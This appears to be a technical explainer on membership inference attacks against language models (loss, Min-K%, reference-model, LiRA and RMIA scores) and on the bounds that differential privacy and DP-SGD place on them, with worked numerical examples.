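# Differential privacy and heuristic defences against membership inference in language models

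## How membership inference works on a language model

A membership inference attack guesses, from a model's behaviour, whether a given text was in the model's training data. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. The attacker already has the text, or something close to it, and wants to know only whether it was a member. The idea came from genomics, where Nils Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that published summary statistics could reveal whose genome was in a database. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace its later spread to image classifiers and then to language models. Developers defend against these attacks with differential privacy, which comes with a proof, or with heuristic defences that lack one.

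### Loss, perplexity and the two stages of training

A language model takes the beginning of a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers usually train it in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a very large general collection of text, using most texts about once. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller collection chosen for a particular job, such as answering questions about medical records, and usually makes several full passes, called epochs, over that collection.

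Both stages push down the same quantity, the next-token loss. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens and a model with parameters $\theta$, the average loss is

$$\ell_\theta(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $\exp(\ell_\theta(x))$. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) used perplexity to identify texts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had probably memorised.

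Training lowers a model's loss on members and also on similar texts that it never saw. An attack depends on how much more the loss falls on members, a difference known as overfitting. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) showed that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference to work, but the amount of overfitting is a poor guide to how well it works. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) found that some image classifiers were 100 times more vulnerable than others with the same gap between training and test accuracy.

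Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) explain in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* that detection should get harder as the dataset grows and easier as a text recurs more often or the learning rate (the size of each training step) rises. These factors make fine-tuning data easier to detect than pretraining data, on which attacks have a much weaker record.

### The membership game

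Researchers define the attack as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population of texts and flips a fair coin. He adds a particular text $x$ to the set only if the coin lands heads, and then trains the model. The attacker receives $x$ and access to the model. He knows how the training works and can collect his own texts from the same population, but he doesn't know how the coin landed. He has to guess whether $x$ was added. Without the model he would be right half the time, so if he can reliably do better with it, the model leaks information about $x$.

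In the game as Carlini and colleagues define it, the challenger trains a model once, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a text from the training set or a fresh one. Experimenters mostly use this version because one trained model can be used for thousands of rounds. It measures the attacker's success averaged over many texts, whereas flipping the coin before training, to decide whether to include a particular text, isolates the risk to that text.

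The harm from membership inference depends on what the people in the training set have in common. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on the notes of its cancer patients, anyone who learns that a patient's note was in the training set learns that the patient has cancer, even if the model never reproduces a word of the note. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, a model that predicts from blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. It also points out that membership in a dataset drawn from the general population may reveal nothing harmful.

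The attacks described below need the probability that the model gives to each token of $x$. An attacker can get these probabilities from an open-weight model or from an API that returns them, but not from a chat window that returns only text. The terms for this level of access are inconsistent. *Gap-K%* (2026) calls it grey-box, many other papers call it black-box, and Wu and Cao reserve "grey-box" for attackers who hold some of the training data.

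### Measuring an attack

Most attacks compute a score for the text and label it a member if the score exceeds a threshold, as *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes. Lowering the threshold identifies more members but also mislabels more non-members.

Two figures describe that trade-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of members the attack identifies when the attacker sets the threshold high enough that it wrongly flags only a small share of non-members, such as 1% or 0.1%. Random guessing would flag the same share of members as non-members.

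The AUC can hide a disaster for a few people. Take 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and an attack that gives 100 of the members a score no non-member ever reaches but scores all the other texts at random. Its AUC is

$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505,$$

which looks like failure. Yet the attack names 100 members with certainty. Its TPR at 0.1% FPR is about 1.1%, eleven times the rate of a guesser. With only ten such members the AUC falls to 0.5005, and the TPR at 0.1% FPR is a mere 0.2%, so even this measure shows the exposure clearly only at a still lower FPR. Carlini and colleagues argued on these grounds that researchers should report TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or less, since an attack that reliably exposes even a few people has succeeded.

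For each of seven medical datasets, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 diagnostic models on random subsets of the patients. They then computed an AUC for every patient by comparing the models trained on that patient's data with the models trained without it. Some patients had an AUC close to 1 while the aggregate AUC stayed near chance. The models classified scans, electrocardiograms and health records, so these figures may not carry over to language models.

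In a smaller experiment, reported in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, a clinical question-answering model that its developers had fine-tuned on hospital records. They took 10,000 question-answer pairs from the training data and 10,000 from held-out data, and used the loss alone as the score. Members had an average loss of 1.96 and non-members 2.22, equivalent to perplexities of about 7.1 and 9.2. The two groups overlapped so heavily that the AUC was only 0.539, with a TPR of 1.46% at 1% FPR. At that threshold the attack flagged 146 members and 100 non-members, so an accusation would be right 59% of the time, and less often if members were rarer among the texts that the attacker tried. The attack worked about as well on paraphrases of the pairs, so exact wording mattered little here.

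*Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* (2024) reports a stronger signal from an attack on an overfit classifier of oncologists' notes, with an AUC of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.82).

The Llemr result comes from a weak score, however. It puts a floor under the leakage and no ceiling over it.

### The scores, from weakest to strongest

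The plain loss attack uses the loss with its sign reversed:

$$s_{\text{loss}}(x) = -\ell_\theta(x).$$

The loss attack needs one forward pass, meaning one run of the text through the model. But texts differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to membership, so a common sentence outside the training data can have a lower loss than an uncommon sentence inside it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *SOFT*, name this as the attack's main drawback. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on an image classifier and found that the attack was good at identifying non-members but useless for identifying members. It was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely members.

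Min-K% Prob, from Shi and colleagues, discards the easy tokens. The hypothesis is that an unseen text probably contains a few tokens to which the model gives very low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. If $K(x)$ is the set of the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

$$s_{\text{min}}(x) = \frac{1}{|K(x)|}\sum_{x_i \in K(x)} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

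Shi and colleagues chose $k = 20$. The method needs the same access and computation as the loss. On their benchmark the average AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.72, but the members and non-members came from different years, and differences in topic or vocabulary can raise the AUC without any memorisation. The advantage may not hold generally. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) tested Min-K%++, a refined version that standardises each token's log-probability against the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary at that position. On fine-tuned models its average AUC was about 0.03 below that of the plain loss.

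A more direct remedy is to measure the difficulty of the text with a reference model, a second model $\phi$ that did not train on it:

$$s_{\text{ref}}(x) = \ell_\phi(x) - \ell_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_\phi(x)}.$$

The score is high when the target model predicts the text much better than the reference model does. Here is a case with invented numbers:

| Sentence | In the training data? | Target loss | Reference loss | Reference minus target |
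|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The meeting has moved to Monday." | No | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| "The rash returned after her third rituximab infusion." | Yes | 3.2 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

The meeting sentence has the lower loss, so it looks like the member if loss is the only evidence. Any loss threshold that correctly labels the medical sentence a member also mislabels the meeting sentence as one. The reference model also has a low loss on the meeting sentence and a high loss on the medical one. Subtracting the reference model's loss from the target model's removes the difficulty common to both models, and a threshold of 0.5 on the difference classifies both sentences correctly.

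This attack takes one forward pass through each model. Against a fine-tuned model, the attacker can often use the public pretrained version as the reference and train nothing. However, the attack identifies many more members when the reference was trained on data very close to the fine-tuning data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) compares references for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on news summaries, at a 1% FPR. Loss alone identified 3.5% of members. Using the pretrained GPT-2 as the reference raised that to 4.2%, and references trained on similar news from other categories or another source raised it to between 4.8% and 4.9%. Few real attackers would have other articles from the same collection, but a reference trained on them reached 18.9%.

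Better use of the same two models can make up for some of this. Ilić and colleagues look only at positions where the target model's top prediction is wrong, and divide the total increase in log-probability relative to the reference model by the total decrease. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, their attack identified 66.3% of members at 1% FPR, against 17.5% for the best earlier method they tested. The attack needs two forward passes and no training. Their comparison did not include the full form of LiRA, the next attack.

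A single reference model gives one estimate of a text's difficulty and no idea of how far the loss varies from one training run to the next. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues estimates that variation too. The attacker trains many reference models on random subsets of a pool of texts, so that each text is in the training set of about half of them. For the text $x$ he collects the losses of the models that trained on it and, separately, of those that did not. He fits a normal distribution to each group, which takes two means and two variances, and compares how well each distribution accounts for the loss of the target model:

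$$s_{\text{LiRA}}(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell_\theta(x);\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\ell_\theta(x);\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

Carlini and colleagues rescale a classifier's confidence before fitting, but for language models the loss can be used directly. Suppose that models trained on the infusion sentence have a mean loss of about 3.3 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and models trained without it have a mean of about 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The target model's loss of 3.2 is then about 16,000 times more likely if the model was trained on the sentence. For the meeting sentence, suppose the two means are 1.95 and 2.05 and both standard deviations are 0.1. The target model's loss of 2.0 is equally likely in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the attacker learns nothing about membership.

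The Neyman–Pearson lemma supports the use of a ratio because it shows that no test at a given FPR identifies more members than a threshold on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces a whole model to one loss and assumes a normal distribution.

LiRA takes a lot of computing to train its reference models, and the attacker needs data like the developer's to train them on. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models to attack a small GPT-2 trained for 20 epochs on Wikipedia text, and identified 1.4% of members at 0.1% FPR, compared with 0.1% using the loss alone. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pretrained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, and settled on 128 per attack. An offline variant saves some work by training only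 models without $x$, in advance, and measuring how unusual the target's loss would be among them. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still describes LiRA as widely regarded as the best attack of its kind at extremely low FPR. Some papers, including Mattern and colleagues', also use the name LiRA for the far weaker comparison with a single reference model.

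Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed the robust membership inference attack (RMIA) for attackers who can afford only a few reference models. It compares $x$ with a set $Z$ of other texts from the same population. For each text the attacker divides its probability under the target model by its average probability under the reference models $\phi$, and the score is the share of comparison texts that $x$ beats by a factor of at least $\gamma$:

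$$\alpha(x) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{\text{mean}_{\phi}\; p_\phi(x)}, \qquad s_{\text{RMIA}}(x) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\,\#\left\{z \in Z : \frac{\alpha(x)}{\alpha(z)} \ge \gamma\right\}.$$

With the table's single reference model and probabilities averaged per token, $\alpha$ is about 4.1 for the infusion sentence and 1.1 for the meeting sentence. If 990 of 1,000 comparison texts have an $\alpha$ of 4.1 or less, and 550 have an $\alpha$ of 1.1 or less, then at $\gamma = 1$ the infusion sentence scores 0.99 and the meeting sentence scores 0.55.

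Whether RMIA or LiRA is the stronger attack depends on the number of reference models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found RMIA stronger throughout their tests, which were mainly on image classifiers. Hayes and colleagues got mixed results on a language model of 140 million parameters. LiRA was ahead with one or two reference models, RMIA led with four (an AUC of 0.643 against 0.594), and LiRA led again with 64 (0.678 against 0.658). RMIA also needs a large comparison set to work at very low FPR, because with 10,000 texts its score can only change in steps of one ten-thousandth.

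### The two kinds of defence

Differential privacy limits how much the coin flip in the membership game can change the probability of producing any given trained model. It therefore limits how well any score can infer membership, including the scores above and any not yet invented. It also lowers model quality and requires more computation. A heuristic defence shrinks the differences that known scores detect, for instance by training only a small set of added weights (LoRA) or by paraphrasing the most exposed texts, as Zhang and colleagues do. The evidence that such a defence works comes from testing it against particular attacks, and a stronger attack can overturn that evidence.

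## What differential privacy proves about membership inference

Differential privacy is a property of a training algorithm. Nobody can establish it by inspecting one set of weights, because the definition compares what the algorithm would do on two different datasets. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006 for publishing statistics from databases. In language model training, the trained model takes the place of those statistics.

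### The definition

Let $M$ be a training algorithm that takes a dataset, makes some random choices along the way and outputs a model. Two datasets are neighbours if one of them contains a single extra record and they otherwise agree. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, call $M$ $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

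$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The inequality must hold with the two datasets in either order. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 7.4 at ε = 2 and 2,981 at ε = 8. If both parameters were zero, the algorithm would have to produce the same output distribution for every dataset, so it could learn nothing from the data.

A deterministic algorithm can't usefully meet the definition. If adding one record changes the weights at all, some output has probability 1 on one dataset and 0 on the other, and no finite factor can bound the ratio of those probabilities. Training therefore needs randomness, which usually comes from the noise that DP-SGD, the standard private training method, adds to the gradients.

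The term δ permits rare exceptions, which can be serious. An algorithm that publishes each record with probability δ and otherwise ignores its data satisfies the definition with ε = 0. If δ were $1/N$ for a dataset of $N$ records, that algorithm would publish one record on average. Developers therefore often set δ to $1/N^c$ with $c$ above 1, according to *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025).

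The developer also has to decide what counts as a record, and authors define neighbouring datasets differently. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) count two datasets as neighbours if swapping one record for another turns one into the other, instead of adding or removing a record. A swap is one removal plus one addition, so an algorithm that guarantees ε for additions and removals guarantees only 2ε for swaps, if δ is small enough to ignore.

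### A ceiling on every attack

Let the record $x$ be the earlier sentence about the rituximab infusion, and let $D$ be the rest of the training data. The attacker may compute any score and choose any threshold. Let $S$ be the set of models for which he answers "member".

His true-positive rate is the probability that training with the sentence produces a model in that set:

$$\text{TPR} = \Pr[M(D \cup \{x\}) \in S].$$

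His false-positive rate is the probability that training without it does:

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr[M(D) \in S].$$

The two datasets are neighbours, so the definition applies directly:

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta.$$

A companion bound comes from the models on which he answers "non-member". Their probability is $1 - \text{FPR}$ without the sentence and $1 - \text{TPR}$ with it. Applying the definition with the datasets exchanged gives

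$$1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta,$$

and rearranging gives

$$\text{TPR} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \delta - \text{FPR}).$$

The companion formula gives a tighter bound at high FPRs. At ε = 2 and an FPR of 50%, the first formula gives a meaningless upper bound of 369% on the TPR, while the companion gives 93%. When δ = 0, the two bounds are equal at an FPR of $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is about 12% for ε = 2.

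In 2010, Wasserman and Zhou interpreted differential privacy as a limit on such tests. Kairouz and colleagues proved the converse, that an algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if every attack on every pair of neighbours stays under both ceilings. Differential privacy is therefore equivalent to a limit on membership inference in the strong version of the game, where the attacker may know everything except the coin flip.

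The table gives the ceilings with δ ignored. A δ of $10^{-5}$ would raise the TPR figures by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest AUC, one record added or removed | Highest AUC, random members against random non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.525 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 0.881 | 0.982 |
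| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.9997 | 0.9999999 |

At ε = 2, if the attacker flags the model in one of every hundred training runs without the infusion sentence, it can flag the model in at most 7.4 of every hundred runs with the sentence. At ε = 8, the limit restricts almost nothing until the FPR falls below about 0.03%. At an FPR of 0.001%, the attacker can detect the sentence in at most about 3% of the runs that include it.

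Bayes' rule turns these rates into a limit on belief. With δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds that $x$ was a member by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives the resulting ceiling on his belief for any starting probability $\lambda$:

$$\Pr[x \text{ is a member} \mid \text{model}] \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}\lambda}{e^{\varepsilon}\lambda + 1 - \lambda}.$$

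An attacker who starts out 50% confident that a record was in the training data can become at most 88% confident at ε = 2. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach only about 7%. At ε = 8, however, confidence can rise from 1% to 97%.

Researchers needed several attempts to get the best bound on the attacker's advantage, meaning his TPR minus his FPR. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* gave $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, which exceeds 1, and so excludes nothing, once ε passes 0.69. *That which we call private* (2019) lowered the limit to $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$ when δ is zero. The present form, discussed in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022), is

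$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1},$$

and it holds even for an attacker who sees the dataset and the candidate records. At ε = 1 and δ = 0 the three formulas give 1.72, 0.63 and 0.46.

The last of these bounds is the tightest possible using ε alone. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022) proves that some ε-differentially private algorithm lets the best attacker guess correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$, which is the accuracy that this advantage implies. One such algorithm publishes a single bit saying whether $x$ was in the data, and the bit is false with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. At ε = 2, the bit is correct 88% of the time. Real training runs reveal less to the attacker, but a bound that depends only on ε must also hold for this algorithm.

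### The ceiling on AUC

Plot the highest possible TPR against the FPR. With δ ignored, the ceiling is made of two straight lines. One starts at (0, 0) with slope $e^{\varepsilon}$ and the other ends at (1, 1) with slope $e^{-\varepsilon}$. They meet where the FPR is $c = 1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and the TPR is $1 - c$. The area underneath is a triangle plus a trapezium:

$$\text{AUC} \le \tfrac{1}{2}c(1-c) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)\big[(1-c) + 1\big] = 1 - c = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

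*Differential privacy and the AUC* (2014) reaches the same value by integration.

This AUC is for one record across many training runs. It is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a model trained with $x$ than to one trained without it, similar to the figure Knolle and colleagues computed for each patient. Most experiments instead train one model and rank many members against many non-members, and the upper bound on the AUC is higher for them.

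To see why, draw a member $x$ and a non-member $z$ of the same model at random, and let $q$ be the chance that $x$ gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Now exchange the two records, so that $z$ is in the training set and $x$ is out. This takes one removal and one addition. The probability of any outcome, including "$x$ scores higher", therefore changes by at most a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$. But after the exchange that outcome means that a non-member has beaten a member. If the split into members and non-members was random, both arrangements were equally likely, so this happens with probability $1 - q$ on average. Hence

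$$q \le e^{2\varepsilon}(1 - q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{AUC} = q \le \frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{1+e^{2\varepsilon}}.$$

The random split is essential. When members and non-members come from different years, as in the benchmark of Shi and colleagues, an attacker might sort them by date without using the model, and no amount of training noise would lower the resulting AUC.

The ceiling is therefore a useful check on experiments. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a small open model, with differential privacy and attacked it with RMIA. At ε = 0.1, the LoRA versions had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.53 on four datasets similar to the pretraining data, below the ceiling of 0.55. Full fine-tuning gave 0.77 on a collection of books and 0.80 on computer code. A correct implementation can't average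 AUCs that high on a random split. The AUC on the books was also slightly lower at ε = 8 (0.75), even though that guarantee is far looser.

Something other than the leakage that the guarantee permits probably separated the two groups. The groups may have differed before training began, or the attack's reference model may have supplied some of the signal. An error in the private training could also produce these AUCs. Whatever the cause, they don't measure how much leakage an ε of 0.1 allows.

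### What "every attack" includes

The derivation fixes the dataset, the record and the attacker's decision rule. As Dong and colleagues point out, the probabilities come only from the randomness of the algorithm. The inequality therefore holds for every choice of dataset, record and rule, even if the attacker picks the dataset and record that suit him best. A very unusual patient note has the same formal guarantee as a routine one.

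Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, stress that the guarantee holds even if the attacker already knows every record but one. *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* goes further and considers an attacker who lacks only one bit of information about one person. The derivation also places no limit on the attacker's computing power. An attacker who trained a million reference models for LiRA would still only be choosing a set $S$, so the guarantee would still apply.

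The protection extends to whatever anyone later does with the weights, a property called post-processing. Suppose a function $g$ turns the model into something else, such as a compressed model or a transcript of its answers. The output $g(M(D))$ lands in a set $T$ exactly when $M(D)$ lands in the set of models that $g$ maps into $T$. The definition already covers that set of models, so the guarantee also holds for the output of $g$. The developer can therefore publish the weights, and others can query them or fine-tune them on other data, without weakening the guarantee for the original records.

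Analysing the same records again can weaken the guarantee. Kairouz and colleagues recall the basic rule that $k$ analyses of the same data, each with parameters $(\varepsilon, \delta)$, together satisfy $(k\varepsilon, k\delta)$. If a hospital releases two models trained on the same notes, each with ε = 2, this rule guarantees only a combined ε of 4. More careful accounting often gives a smaller total, but the second release still adds to it.

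### "No attack we tried" and "no attack can"

Written out in full, the theorem has the form

$$\forall D\;\; \forall x\;\; \forall \mathcal{A}: \quad \text{TPR}_{\mathcal{A}}(D, x) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}_{\mathcal{A}}(D, x) + \delta,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is an attack and $\forall$ means "for every". A typical test of a heuristic defence supports a much smaller statement: for attacks $\mathcal{A}_1, \dots, \mathcal{A}_k$ on dataset $D_0$, the success rate averaged over the records was close to guessing. The test covers a handful of attacks where the theorem covers all of them, and it replaces "every record" with an average.

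If every attack tested against a defence fails, that is only weak evidence that no attack can succeed, and repeating the same attacks on more data adds little. A real attacker chooses a method after the defence is public, and will not choose one that failed. No new attack can disprove the theorem behind differential privacy, though one may reveal that a piece of software does not correctly implement the algorithm in the proof.

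Averaging over records is a separate weakness. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* illustrates it with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which publishes only whether one chosen person's record is in the dataset. Over a dataset of $N$ records, an attacker's TPR exceeds the FPR by at most $1/N$, so a standard evaluation measures almost no leakage, and less as the dataset grows. For the chosen person, the TPR is 100% and the FPR is zero. Putting those figures into the first bound gives $1 \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot 0 + \delta$, which is false for every finite ε and every δ below 1, so the defence is not differentially private for any such values.

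A proven average-case guarantee can still fail against an attacker who knows more than the attacker it was defined for. Lowy and colleagues define such a guarantee for an attacker who knows a pool of records, a random half of which form the training set. Every ε-differentially private algorithm satisfies their condition with the same ε. The converse is false. They construct an algorithm that meets the condition with ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 but is not differentially private for any finite ε. Replacing one training record can change its output from always 0 to always 1. An attacker who knows only the pool remains uncertain, while one who knows all the other training records can tell the two datasets apart without error.

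Such a condition may be reasonable where the developer is sure what attackers know. But it describes a random training set, so it may not apply to a person whose neighbours in the data are already public.

### A tighter curve than one pair of numbers

The two straight lines above are the tightest ceiling that a single pair (ε, δ) can give. Most algorithms satisfy many such pairs at once, with a smaller ε for a larger δ, and each pair rules out some attacks that the others allow. f-DP, a definition from Dong and colleagues, uses a whole curve instead, which specifies the lowest rate of missed members that any attack can achieve at each FPR.

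Gaussian differential privacy describes a particularly common curve with one number, μ. Imagine that the attacker sees a single draw from a bell curve of standard deviation 1 and has to decide whether its mean is 0 or μ. An algorithm is μ-Gaussian differentially private if detecting any record is at least as hard as this. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the ceiling is

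$$\text{TPR} \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \mu\big).$$

Adding Gaussian noise to a statistic produces exactly this curve in the worst case, and repeated noisy steps approach it. Gomez and colleagues found that it also fits DP-SGD closely. When the noise parameter is at least 2 and training runs for at least 400 steps, the curve overstates the best attack's advantage by at most two percentage points.

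The difference is large at the values of ε that developers often use. The next table uses Gomez and colleagues' conversion from (ε, $10^{-5}$) to μ for algorithms that follow the Gaussian curve.

| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | μ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, from the pair alone | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, from the curve | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 0.24% |
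| 2 | 0.50 | 7.4% | 3.4% | 0.48% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 26% | 7.8% |

So an ε of 8 can still be enough to rule out most confident claims of membership, even if it looks too weak on its own. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a real image classifier trained with DP-SGD at a nominal ε of 8. At 10% FPR, its full trade-off curve limits the TPR to 61%, while the (ε, δ) pair alone would allow more than 99.9%.

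Converting ε and δ to μ requires knowing the algorithm. Some algorithms with ε = 8 and δ = $10^{-5}$ satisfy no Gaussian guarantee, so those two values alone don't justify assuming the better protection. Values of ε quoted at different δ aren't directly comparable. For example, Gaussian noise giving ε = 8 at δ = $10^{-9}$ is more private than Gaussian noise giving ε = 6 at δ = $10^{-5}$.

The US Census Bureau's 2020 figures led to a public dispute of this kind. For its redistricting data, the Bureau announced an ε of 19.61 at δ = $10^{-10}$, which together rule out almost nothing. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) re-examined the guarantee from which the Bureau had calculated that ε. At 1% FPR, the guarantee is as strict as an ε of about 4.25 with δ = 0, which limits the TPR to about 70%. This is weak protection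 against a confident accusation, but considerably stronger than the announced ε suggests.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Better accounting can't make an algorithm private if it adds too little noise. Dong and colleagues regard a μ of 0.5 as reasonably private and 1 as borderline. At μ = 3, an attacker can keep both the false-positive rate and the rate of missed members down to about 7%, and μ = 6 guarantees almost nothing. Known attacks often fail against models with very large ε, but this is an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't explain, so relying on it means assuming that untried attacks would fail too.

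The guarantee also applies to one record at a time, so it weakens when the same text occurs in several records. It covers only the data that the private algorithm processed. If a developer pretrains a model without differential privacy and then fine-tunes it with differential privacy, the guarantee does not cover the pretraining texts.

Even a tiny ε does not stop an attacker from learning facts about a person from other people's data. Suppose a model trained on a hospital's records learns that a certain pattern of blood results usually means cancer. An insurer who has a man's blood results can then infer that he probably has cancer. The insurer could infer this equally well if the man had never been a patient there, because the model learned the pattern from other patients' records.

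Differential privacy deliberately allows inferences about a person that could be made without that person's data. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that differential privacy compares what an attacker learns from a release with what the attacker would have learned had the person's data been removed first. If the comparison were instead between the attacker's knowledge before and after the release, the discovery that smoking causes cancer would violate every smoker's privacy. Specialists took the same position in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a reply to a working paper by Kenny and colleagues about the Census Bureau's system.

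Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, argue that accurate inference from other people's records can disclose private information, and they study how far differentially private answers permit it. The man with the blood results may agree with them, but his complaint is about what the model learned from everyone else, since leaving his record out would not have helped him. A defence against membership inference is therefore the wrong remedy for his complaint.

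## Training a language model with differential privacy

The standard way to train a model with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) gave it the form that developers still use. At every training step, DP-SGD limits each record's influence and adds noise to obscure it. Adding noise once, to the finished weights, would be simpler, but nobody can say in general how far one record moves those weights, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

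### One step with three records

An ordinary training step computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of records. The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. DP-SGD adds clipping and noise. With $N$ records, an expected batch size $B$, a clipping norm $C$, a noise multiplier σ and a learning rate $\eta$, one step goes as follows:

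1. Put each record in the batch independently with probability $q = B/N$.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each record in the batch separately.
3. If a gradient is longer than $C$, shrink it to length $C$ without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add to each coordinate a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$.
5. Divide by $B$ and update the weights.

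In symbols,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} g_i \cdot \min\Big\{1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big\} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$

Take a model with only two weights, and let $C = 1$, σ = 1 and $B = 3$. The batch happens to contain three records:

| Record | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note on the rituximab infusion | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
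| Routine note | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| Discharge letter | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, −0.6). If the noise is (−0.7, 0.4), the noisy sum is (0.2, −0.2), and dividing by three gives (0.067, −0.067). Ordinary training would use the average of the unclipped gradients, (1.1, 0.53). Clipping alone reversed the sign of the second coordinate, because the infusion note no longer outweighs the other two records.

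Without the infusion note, the clipped sum would have been (0.3, −1.4), which is exactly 1 away from (0.9, −0.6). No record can move the sum by more than $C$, however unusual its text, so the noise makes the two sums hard to tell apart. With 3,000 records in the same proportions, the sum would be (900, −600) and the noise would still be about 1 in each coordinate, so it would hardly affect the update.

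### From noise to ε

The privacy guarantee is computed rather than measured (*Privacy Amplification Without Independence*, 2026). A program called a privacy accountant computes ε from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate $q$, the number of steps $T$ and a chosen δ, without using the training text or the finished model. The clipping norm is not an input because the noise scales with it.

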